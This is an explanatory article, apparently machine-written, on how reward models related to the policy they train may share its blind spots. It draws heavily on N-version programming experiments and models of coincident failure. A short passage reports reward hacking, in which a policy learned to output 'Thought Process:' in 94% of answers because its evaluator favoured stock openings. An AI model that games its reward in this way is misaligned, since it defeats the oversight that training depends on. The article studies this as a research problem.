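# Shared blind spots between a reward model and the policy it trains

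## What a reward model can miss, and when the miss is shared

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's output. In language model training, the model being improved, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores stand in for the opinions of people, who cannot read millions of answers. Developers often build both models from the same pretrained language model or closely related ones, so the two may make the same mistakes. When the reward model scores one of the policy's errors as good work, training reinforces the error.

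Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, reproduces an error of this sort. Randy has drawn 5 pictures, Peter 3 more than that, and Quincy 20 more than Peter, and the question is how many there are in all. The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy. Then it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The sum is 41. The evaluator was a larger model from the same series, with 7 billion parameters, which received the problem and the solution but no answer key. It gave the solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to count as acceptance. (This evaluator was an ordinary chat model with a yes-or-no prompt, not a model trained to give scores, but its verdict did the same job in training.)

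### How the score reaches the policy

For a language model, a policy is a probability distribution over the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word, given the prompt and the text so far. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) sets out the rest of the definition: multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response, and reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward,

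J = E[ r(x, y) ],

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy samples, and r(x, y) its score. The algorithm samples responses and shifts the policy's parameters towards each one in proportion to its reward. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training on text, except that the reward multiplies each response's contribution. Correctness appears nowhere in the update. It can influence the policy only through r.

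The usual recipe, as laid out by Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. People compare responses in the second step because grading them is harder. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found early on that their labelers struggled to give consistent absolute scores. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use for their own reward models:

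P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

A response that scores one point higher than its rival should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Training sets the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

### Why the two models start from the same place

Ziegler and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model as copies of the same version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. They gave the reward model a new final layer that produced a single number. They started it from GPT-2 because it "needs to understand language", and the 5,000 to 60,000 human comparisons they had for each task were hardly enough to teach it English, though they were enough to teach it a preference.

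The reward model and the policy still often start from the same fine-tuned model, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes making the reward model by replacing the layer that turns the fine-tuned model's internal representation into next-token probabilities with one that turns it into a score. Everything below that layer starts out identical to the policy's network. In *RRC* (2026), the policy and one of the reward models both start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

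Developers pair related models partly for convenience. Models that split text into different tokens are awkward to combine in training, and Malik and colleagues left such pairs out of their training runs for that reason. But they also found that related models performed better. They trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B, against 17 reward models. Its average score over nine tasks started at 54.1 and rose in the best run to above 60.3, the score of a comparable model trained on the same preferences by a simpler method. Reward models built from a different starting model than the policy's did much worse. Several that topped the benchmark often failed to improve the policy at all, and Malik and colleagues advise developers to choose a reward model from the policy's own lineage. So a developer who pairs closely related models may be following the best available advice.

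The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model that voted on its own open-ended answers to supply feedback. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the overlap is complete on tasks that are hard to verify. The same network serves as policy and reward model, and training improves its answering and judging together. DeepSeek expects this to make the scoring more robust because the model's reasoning ability feeds into its judgments. The company uses a rule or a test case instead where one can settle whether an answer is right, so shared errors are most worrying on tasks without such a check.

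Two models can be "related" in several ways. They may have the same architecture, or network design. They may have learned from the same pretraining data, which can happen even between companies that never exchange anything, because both collected the same web pages. Or they may share lineage, meaning that one was made using the other's weights or outputs, or that both descend from a third model. A pair can be related in one of these ways but not another. Wang's policy and evaluator belong to the same series, but one has 7 billion parameters and the other 1.5 billion, so neither can be a copy of the other. The final DeepSeek-V4 model learned to match the outputs of more than ten specialist models, so it descends from all of them. Malik and colleagues' example of a mismatched pair, a Llama Instruct reward model with a Tulu policy, joins two descendants of the same pretrained Llama base that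 differ only in what their developers did after pretraining.

### What makes a blind spot shared

The share of answers that are wrong and still get through is a product of two numbers:

P(undetected error) = P(policy errs) × P(evaluator accepts, given the error).

The second factor is the evaluator's false-positive rate, the share of the policy's errors that it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the rate the same way. Suppose the policy gets 10% of its answers wrong. If the evaluator accepts 10% of those errors, then 1% of all answers are errors it let through, and if it accepts 60%, the figure rises to 6%.

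An evaluator and a policy share a blind spot when the policy tends to make a kind of error that the evaluator tends to accept, and the two occur together more often than their separate rates predict. A high false-positive rate doesn't by itself show this, because evaluators accept some kinds of error more readily than others and policies make some kinds more often than others. Suppose an evaluator accepts 60% of arithmetic slips and 10% of misread questions, which gives a false-positive rate of 35% on a test set with equal numbers of each. If it scores two policies that each err on 10% of answers, the separate rates predict that 3.5% of each policy's answers will be undetected errors. But if the first policy only misreads questions and the second only makes arithmetic slips, the actual figures are 1% and 6%. The second policy shares a blind spot with the evaluator, and the excess of 2.5 percentage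 points over the predicted rate measures how much they share.

A single accepted error, such as the sum of 31, therefore can't establish a shared blind spot. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter evaluator accepted 22% of that policy's wrong answers. A Llama evaluator with 3 billion parameters accepted 54% of them, and a Qwen evaluator of the same size accepted 36%, when Wang set each to accept 80% of the correct ones. The Llama evaluator, which is unrelated to the policy, did worse than the Qwen one, but it may simply be a worse judge of arithmetic. Finding out would require testing both on answers from other models. Accuracy on the policy's own answers can't serve as the control, because any shared blind spot would already have lowered it.

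Three other faults are easy to confuse with a shared blind spot. The first is that an evaluator may be inaccurate no matter who wrote the answer. On most of RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. The best model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1 out of 100 and scored 66.3 on prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter. Many of the misses behind such scores could be unrelated to any kinship between the evaluator and the policy, and replacing the evaluator with an equally weak one from another developer would not remove them.

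An evaluator may also favour its own style, which raises the scores of right and wrong answers alike. This distorts a ranking of different models, but it matters less when all the candidates come from one policy and have much the same style, because a bonus that every answer receives cancels out of the comparison. In data, this preference can be hard to distinguish from a shared blind spot. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far evaluators' mistakes overlap, beyond chance, with those of the models they judged. Evaluators gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and treat it as a wider form of self-preference, which barring a model from judging its own answers would not be enough to prevent. But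 the higher scores don't establish a shared blind spot, because they could come from rejecting fewer right answers rather than accepting more wrong ones.

In reward hacking, a policy raises its score without getting better at the task, and the flaw it exploits need not be one it shared at the start. Gupta and Joshi describe an evaluator that approved stock opening phrases, and a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". An untrained policy hardly ever answers a question that way, so the first factor in the product began near zero and training drove it up. A shared blind spot, by contrast, is present from the first step. Wang prints a fluent, wrong solution that an even smaller Qwen policy wrote before any reinforcement learning, and that a Qwen evaluator already accepted.

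### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about related reward models, and for making rules about them, comes down to five claims:

1. Things built separately from common sources fail together more often than chance predicts.
2. Policies and reward models have such sources in common.
3. A related evaluator therefore accepts more of the policy's errors than an equally accurate unrelated one would.
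4. Training makes accepted errors more frequent.
5. Requiring evaluators to differ from the policy would prevent much of this.

In software engineering experiments, people separately wrote programs to the same specification, and the experimenters counted the inputs on which several programs failed at once. Some overlap is expected by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. Only agreement above that level is evidence that the models have something in common.

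The second premise is hard to dispute given how developers start their reward models. The argument depends mostly on the third, which doesn't follow from the first two as easily as "therefore" suggests. Producing an answer and checking one are different tasks. A model that would have written 31 might still catch the error when asked to check the sum, and a reward model related to the policy might also follow its reasoning better than an unrelated one would. Settling this requires a direct comparison of related and unrelated evaluators.

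A simple mechanism explains the fourth premise. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each relative to the group's average. If it samples eight answers, four might be right, two wrong but accepted, and two wrong and rejected. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average is 0.75, so each accepted answer gets +0.25 and each rejected one gets −0.75, before the algorithm rescales these values. The two accepted errors are rewarded exactly as much as the right answers. If the policy stops producing the rejected errors, accepted errors rise from two in eight answers to two in six.

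This kind of growth has limits because it comes entirely from the contrast with rejected answers. If the evaluator accepts all eight answers, the policy doesn't change. *Reward Blindness* (2026) simulates models that write database queries and finds that when the reward checks only the result of running a query, errors that leave the result unchanged stay at their initial rate. Growth also depends on the initial policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that wrongly scored outputs barely affect training if the initial policy is unlikely enough to produce them, so errors the policy already makes are more likely to grow.

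Whether an error survives training also seems to depend on how consistently the evaluator accepts it. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the experimenters gave a model the same wrong string as a candidate answer on every prompt and varied the number of prompts on which it was accepted. The string became less common if it was rejected on even some prompts. When it was accepted on all of them, its frequency held roughly steady at one learning rate and rose at the next one up. An error that an evaluator sometimes catches may therefore disappear without any change to the evaluator, at least in a setting this artificial.

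The fifth premise is about what to do, and it can fail even if the other four hold. A different evaluator helps only if its blind spots are different, and some blind spots don't come from the base model. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise articles, it learned mostly to copy whole sentences. Their labelers rated the results highly, possibly because some used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A reward model built on a different base model would have learned from the same labels.

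## Experiments with programs written by separate people

Decades before language models, software engineers wanted to know whether programs written separately also fail independently. The question mattered for N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in 1977. In this method, several people or teams write a program to the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer. Engineers already used identical spare parts to guard against worn-out hardware, but identical copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so the versions have to come from different people.

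The expected gain came from multiplying failure rates. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and one version's failure has no bearing on the others. Any two of them then fail together on one input in a million. Three versions make three pairs, so the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million. In general, if each version fails with probability p, the three-version system fails with probability

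3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

By this calculation, a system of three programs of ordinary quality is more than 300 times as reliable as any one of them. Some advocates concluded that developers could test each version less, and one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Others proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on a large number of inputs and treating every agreement as a correct answer, so that nobody has to work out the right answers by hand.

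Bishop (1995) points out in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that N-version programming can rest on either of two assumptions. The weaker is that separate teams will tend to make different mistakes. Multiplying failure rates requires the stronger assumption of failure independence, which means that one version's failure on an input doesn't change the probability that another fails on it.

### Knight and Leveson's test

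In some early experiments with N-version programming, the experimenters counted an answer as correct when the versions agreed, so they could not detect errors that the versions shared. Other experiments found shared faults but were not designed to test whether versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

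Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for the same simplified anti-missile system. The problem came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points that represent radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and outputs whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, but let them choose their methods and consult textbooks. An earlier experiment with the same problem had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students.

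Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. The inputs were different for each program, because a common test might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 results, most of them intermediate, and a program failed on an input if it got any of them wrong or crashed. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such inputs would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

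Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

If two versions fail independently, one on a of the million inputs and the other on b, they should fail together on about ab/1,000,000 inputs. Version 3 failed on 2,297 inputs and version 20 on 936, so by chance they should have failed together on about two. Adding up the expected counts for all 351 pairs, with a small correction for inputs on which more than two versions fail, gives about 127 inputs with a coincident failure. About 90 of these come from pairs that include the worst version.

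Two or more versions actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the prediction. To test whether luck could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson divided it by the standard deviation that independence implies, which is close to the square root of 127:

z = (1,255 − 127) / √127 ≈ 100.

Their test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been grounds to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Failures shared by three or more versions were even further from chance, occurring on 704 inputs when the same calculation predicts less than one. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed together.

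### Mistakes that several programmers made

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the code, about half of which involved more than one program. They described two of the shared faults in detail.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers only to a limited precision. Because the cosine barely changes near 0 and 180 degrees, two different angles there could pass as equal. The other mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. If the points are in line, the angle is 180 degrees when that point is between the other two and 0 degrees otherwise. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

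Knight and Leveson attributed both mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, of numerical analysis in one case and geometry in the other, rather than to the specification. A shared university didn't explain the overlap either, because all the common faults they had analysed by then involved programs from both universities. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs that made version 8, from Virginia, fail. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that had several faults in common with others.

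Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same inputs, because the rest of each program determined when the mistake caused a failure. Comparing cosines caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that did it, but more than one of these programs failed for this reason on only eight inputs. The missing 180-degree case made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37, all among those 231.

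Faults that only one program had were often simple slips, such as typing the wrong array index, while shared faults were generally more obscure. Knight and Leveson offered two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, an idea that other researchers had just begun to work out mathematically. Or programmers may make many kinds of mistakes, and compilers and tests may catch those unique to one program more readily than those that several share.

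### The dispute over method

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment in a series of papers. They argued that it had measured a casual classroom exercise instead of N-version programming as they practised it at the University of California, Los Angeles. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered each objection in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

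Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method in Avizienis's own papers, which was to have people write versions independently. Their programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. Their average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, against 27% in an experiment by Kelly with 18 programs, though they granted that Kelly might have picked difficult inputs. The objection about students also applied to UCLA, whose programmers were students working in pairs for a summer on a full-time salary. Knight and Leveson thought that professionals' errors might be less random than students' and so overlap more, but they had only one anecdote as evidence. A participant with more than ten years' professional experience had written a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

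The critics also thought 200 test cases far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs beforehand and that the 200 cases were only a final screen. More testing might not have helped. In a study of eight programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused coincident failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. The UCLA group's own counts are tiny, but they fit the idea that testing removes individual faults faster than shared ones. Among the 82 faults the group removed from six programs before acceptance, one pair was identical. Later testing found five more faults, two of which were identical.

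The critics' main evidence that better methods gave different results was that the UCLA experiment had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson objected that the UCLA group had never tested whether the failures were independent, and that counting identical faults couldn't settle the question. In their own programs, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the code, had made versions fail on the same inputs.

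The critics also thought that Knight and Leveson's smaller problem left less room for programs to differ, since its specification ran to six pages and UCLA's to 64. Knight and Leveson concluded that the longer specification left less room, because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. The UCLA group had admitted that part of it was too detailed. Programs written to it had nearly the same design, so comparing them with each other would not reveal many shared faults.

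Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failing whenever two versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph objected that the system produces a wrong result only when the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a majority has still failed to do its job, and that voting on each of the 241 results separately did not change their findings. Whether wrong answers match matters more when one program checks another, because a mismatch at least reveals an error. A reward model that gives a yes-or-no verdict lacks this safeguard because it can only accept or reject a wrong answer.

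Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on whether failures were independent. They had also claimed less than their critics supposed. They said that their result held for one application and that N-version systems might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that such systems were useless. Later experiments partly support the critics' separate belief that a careful process reduces shared faults.

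### What later experiments found

NASA sponsored a larger study, in which twenty two-person teams at four universities each wrote a program for part of an aircraft's or spacecraft's navigation system. Each program had to calculate the vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might have failed. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), including Knight and Kelly, analysed the twenty programs. They too rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

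In Bishop's account, the average three-version system in this study reduced failures by a factor of only four compared with a single program. Between 60% and 80% of the possible triples, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, while a tenth of them reduced failures by 20% or less. Knight and Leveson's reply lists failure rates for the same programs that imply an average reduction by a factor of 30. The two averages probably differ because the analyses weight operating conditions differently, and the reduction varied enormously between conditions. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) puts the factor at 2 when one sensor had already failed and the rest were working, and at 64 when another failed during the run.

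The specification caused some of the worst overlaps. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that system testing of the NASA programs found 61 distinct faults. Seven were shared, and most of these were trivial and easy to catch with proper testing. Only two of the seven were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. This matches the other early experiments in Bishop's review. In the German KFK experiment, which had three versions of a program to shut down a reactor, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

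The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) is an extreme case, in which every fault came from something the specification left out or left unclear. Teams of experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland, working under good quality control, each wrote a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. A comparison of the finished programs found no design mistakes. Even so, the teams often filled the gaps in the specification differently. Five of the faults occurred in only one program, and two occurred in two.

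The shared errors in PODS came from the specification itself, whereas Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes while working from a sound one. Adding a fourth team from a fourth country would not have fixed the PODS specification. The labels in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, which favoured copied sentences, were a similar common source of error.

Later experiments paid more attention to the specification and to how changes reached the teams. In the UCLA experiment, six teams wrote a flight controller in six programming languages. Of the 93 faults, Bishop counts only two common faults caused by the specification. One came from illegible text and the other from a team's failure to act on a revision. The University of Iowa and Rockwell tightened the procedure further for another flight controller. After a first acceptance test, seven of the twelve analysed programs had no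 known faults, and the average triple failed about 13 times less often than a single program. When the voting system could also correct a program's errors during the run, the average triple failed about 58 times less often. After a second acceptance test, eleven of the twelve programs were fault-free, so no triple could contain two faulty programs.

So good procedure does seem to reduce shared faults, as Avizienis and colleagues had argued, but much of the improvement came from having better programs. The remaining failures may not have been independent, and Bishop thinks some dependence could still have limited the gain. He also suspects that Knight and Leveson's problem was close to a worst case because of the way its conditions combine.

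The most favourable result comes from a repeat of the NASA problem 17 years later. In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote programs to a corrected version of the same specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), ran them on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty of the programs never failed, and two programs failed together on only 57 inputs. Given the individual failure counts, independent failures would have produced about 63 such inputs, so there was no overall excess of shared failures. Lyu was one of the critics whom Knight and Leveson had answered.

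This evidence for independence is much weaker than Knight and Leveson's evidence against it. Only four programs failed, and one of them took part in every coincident failure. That program was badly made, and its programmers had typed in some results for particular test cases by hand. One pair also failed together on 25 inputs, when independence predicts about eight, while the other pairs failed together less often than predicted.

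During development, the Hong Kong students repeated some of the Americans' mistakes. Eleven of the NASA teams forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits, and so did four of the Hong Kong teams, although they worked in a different language, on another continent, and from a specification whose early errors had been fixed. The most common fault among the Hong Kong teams, shared by 13 of the 34, was in the display, one of the simplest parts of the program. Cai and colleagues suggest that programmers gave it too little attention. People can therefore make the same mistake on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

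### Whether three ordinary programs beat one good one

Voting can improve reliability even when program versions don't fail independently, provided their failures differ enough. The gains below are from voting among three versions, in the experiments with published or recoverable figures.

| Experiment | Programs | How many times less often the average triple failed than the average program |
|---|---|---|
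| Kelly, UCLA | 18 | 1.4 |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 19 |
| NASA | 20 | 4 in Bishop's account; 2 to 64 by sensor condition |
| Iowa/Rockwell, after the first acceptance test | 12 | 13; 58 with error correction |
| Cai and colleagues | 34 | about 460 |

Cai and colleagues put their gain at about 15,000, but they counted each coincident failure of a pair as the failure of one triple, when every pair belongs to 32 of the possible triples. The table gives the corrected figure. If Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, their average triple would have been about 640 times better than a single program. Dependence between the programs reduced that gain to a factor of 19.

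A triple costs more than a single program, though, and a developer could spend the extra money on making one program better. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that three versions are still the better use of the money, especially where failures are expensive. Hatton accepted that failures are dependent, but judged that a triple of ordinary programs improves on the reliability of one of its members by a larger factor than a state-of-the-art program improves on that of an ordinary one. Hatton expected this advantage to grow as developers aimed for higher reliability.

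Littlewood and colleagues tested that last expectation on existing data. They removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's set one at a time, to imitate a better development process, and recalculated the gain from voting. The gain fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen, which broadly supports Hatton. In the NASA programs, by contrast, voting helped least in the sensor condition where single programs were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but they considered the conflict enough to reject the idea that diversity is always the more cost-effective choice.

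In 2001, Lui Sha concluded that one reliable program is almost always a better use of a limited budget than three that vote, as Pike (2009) reports in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*. Pike agrees that N-version programming improves reliability, but thinks the improvement is too small to compete with other ways of tolerating faults. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005), by contrast, accepted that separate teams make similar mistakes but still thought that a diverse pair probably offers more than trying to write a single highly reliable program.

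The experiments with students can't decide between these views, because they compare three programs with one that cost a third as much. Six of Knight and Leveson's programs never failed, and any of them would have done better than the average triple. But all 27 had passed their acceptance tests, so a developer could not have known which six to pick. Bishop treats the choice as a gamble. If each program has a probability q of being free of faults, at least two out of three are fault-free with probability q²(3 − 2q). At q = 0.5 that is also 0.5, so the triple offers no advantage by this measure. At q = 0.9 the risk is about a third of a single program's, and at q = 0.99 about a thirtieth. Voting helps most, then, when the programs are already good. (The calculation is pessimistic about triples with two faulty members, which often fail on different inputs.)

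The results of small experiments also depend heavily on a few programs. In Knight and Leveson's study, the worst program accounted for half of all the individual failures. Programming contests offer far larger samples. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) drew on more than 2.5 million programs that people around the world had submitted to a contest website, for over 1,500 problems. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs for one of these problems. No single bad program can dominate samples this large, although they can't show how a professional team with a safety engineer would perform.

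### One program as a check on another

A policy and its reward model are more like a program and its checker than like three programs that vote. By Knight and Leveson's counts, when one of two programs picked at random from their 27 fails on an input, the other also fails about 1.8% of the time. Independent failures would put that figure at 0.05%, so the programs shared blind spots at 36 times the rate expected by chance. Even so, a second program used as a checker would have caught about 98% of the first one's failures, and more if the two sometimes gave different wrong answers.

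A 36-fold increase was possible only because Knight and Leveson's programs failed so rarely. The evaluators that Wang tested accepted between 22% and 54% of a policy's wrong answers, and a rate of 22% can't grow fivefold without exceeding 100%. But if shared blind spots only doubled that rate, the evaluators would accept another 22 of every 100 errors, whereas the 36-fold increase among Knight and Leveson's programs let through fewer than two more per 100.

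## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Programmers who never speak to each other can still make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the anti-missile problem were hardest, the answers were similar. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) presents a mathematical model in which some inputs are more likely than others to make a program fail. In this model, programs written by teams with no contact still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

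### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee imagine the population of all programs that people might write to a specification, and they treat commissioning a program as drawing one from it at random. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of the population that fails on x. They called θ the intensity of coincident errors, but most later authors call it the difficulty function.

Now suppose a developer commissions two programs from teams with no contact, which amounts to two separate draws. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and neither draw affects the other, so

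P(both fail on x) = θ(x)².

On any single input, then, the two programs do fail independently. But inputs vary in use, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The last step rearranges the definition of variance. (E[θ])² is the joint failure rate predicted by multiplying the two programs' failure rates. Variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value on practically every input. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes joint failures more common than they would be if the programs failed independently.

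Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.1. Then

E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0010.

If the two programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would be 0.0109², or about 0.00012. They fail together about 8 times as often because a failure is evidence that the input is hard. Once one program has failed, there is a 92% chance that the input was hard, so the other program's chance of failing rises from 1.1% to 9.2%.

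Dividing the joint rate by the independent prediction gives 1 + Var(θ)/(E[θ])², so what counts is how much difficulty varies relative to its average. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Both land tails on 26% of tosses, barely above the 25% that independence predicts. Reliable programs can be much further from independence. In another of their examples, no program fails on 99% of inputs and at most a tenth of programs fail on any of the rest. The average program fails about once in 5,000 inputs, but two programs fail together roughly 145 times as often as independence predicts. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion takes 17 versions, when the independent calculation calls for five. (Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ and picked a distribution that they thought plausible.)

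Adding versions can make the result less reliable. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a single program picked at random is right on that input 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of a very large number is almost always wrong. On average, three versions are guaranteed to do at least as well as one if no input causes more than half of the population of programs to fail.

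"Difficulty" is a slightly misleading name, because θ(x) is high wherever many programs fail, whatever the reason. The display that 13 of the Hong Kong teams got wrong was one of the simplest parts of their program. A mistake in the specification would push θ close to 1 on the inputs it affects, even if the programming were easy.

The model describes an average over all the possible pairs of programs a developer could have ended up with. A particular pair can do much better than this average. For example, two programs that fail on entirely separate inputs never fail together. A developer usually can't calculate θ for a real project, because that would take many versions of the same program. So the model gives a reason not to assume independence, but it doesn't provide a number to use instead.

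### Building versions by different methods

In Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, the teams may also work by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own population of possible programs and so its own difficulty function. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, both fail on input x with probability θ_A(x)·θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives

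P(both fail) = E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance, and unlike a variance it can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose both methods have the difficulties from the earlier example, 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0.001 on the rest, but the hard tenth may differ between methods. The joint failure rate then depends on how much the two hard tenths overlap.

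| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard under B | Joint failures per million inputs | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,001 | 8.4 times |
| Half | 511 | 4.3 times |
| A tenth, as expected by chance | 119 | the same |
| None | 21 | 0.18 times |

The formal case for forced diversity takes one more line. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, its average can't be either, and expanding the square gives

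E[θ_A·θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

The left side is the joint failure rate of a mixed pair, and the right side is the average of the joint failure rates for a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs. So a developer who can't tell which method is better does at least as well, on average, by using each method for one program as by picking one method at random for both. If the methods differ at all in which inputs they make hard, the mixed pair does better on average.

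A developer who knows that method A is better than method B may be better off with two A programs than with one from each method. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that this can be true even when B does best on the inputs where A does worst. Suppose that B programs fail on 20% of the inputs that are hard under A and on 50% of all the others. The covariance between the two methods' failure probabilities is then negative, but the mixed pair fails together on about 0.25% of inputs, against 0.10% for two A programs, because B programs fail so often.

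The inequality also covers only pairs in which one correct program is enough. Littlewood and colleagues note that, with majority voting among three programs, one can construct cases where mixing methods does worse than using one method throughout.

It is unclear how often real methods have negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues consider the planted-error experiment rather contrived and see no current way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

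Changing the programming language, an obvious way to make programs more diverse, seems to have modest effects. In the early experiments that Bishop reviewed, the choice of language had little effect on how many faults the versions shared. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares programs written by language models, using a similarity score on which zero means as much overlap in failures as independence predicts. Python programs scored 2.34 against each other and 1.88 against Java programs, so using a different language removed some of the overlap but left most of it.

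### Errors that show only on some inputs

Some inputs can also be more difficult than others because of the structure of the task, even when programmers have no tendency to make the same mistakes. Bishop and F. D. Pullen discovered this when they re-examined the nuclear protection programs from PODS. They modified early versions so that they could switch each fault on or off, then measured how often the two faults in every pair caused failures separately and together. For each pair they calculated a dependency factor, which is the joint failure rate divided by the rate expected if the two faults caused failures independently.

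The factors ranged from far below 1 to far above 1. Most of the high ones came from known problems in the specification. Some of the lowest came from pairs in which one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two programs could never both be wrong on the same input. But some clusters of pairs had nearly identical, high factors even though their faults, input variables and failure rates had little in common.

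The explanation was that this output was a single bit, true if any of several conditions was true. If a program wrongly calculates one condition as true, the output is still correct unless all the other conditions are false. Bishop calls this error masking.

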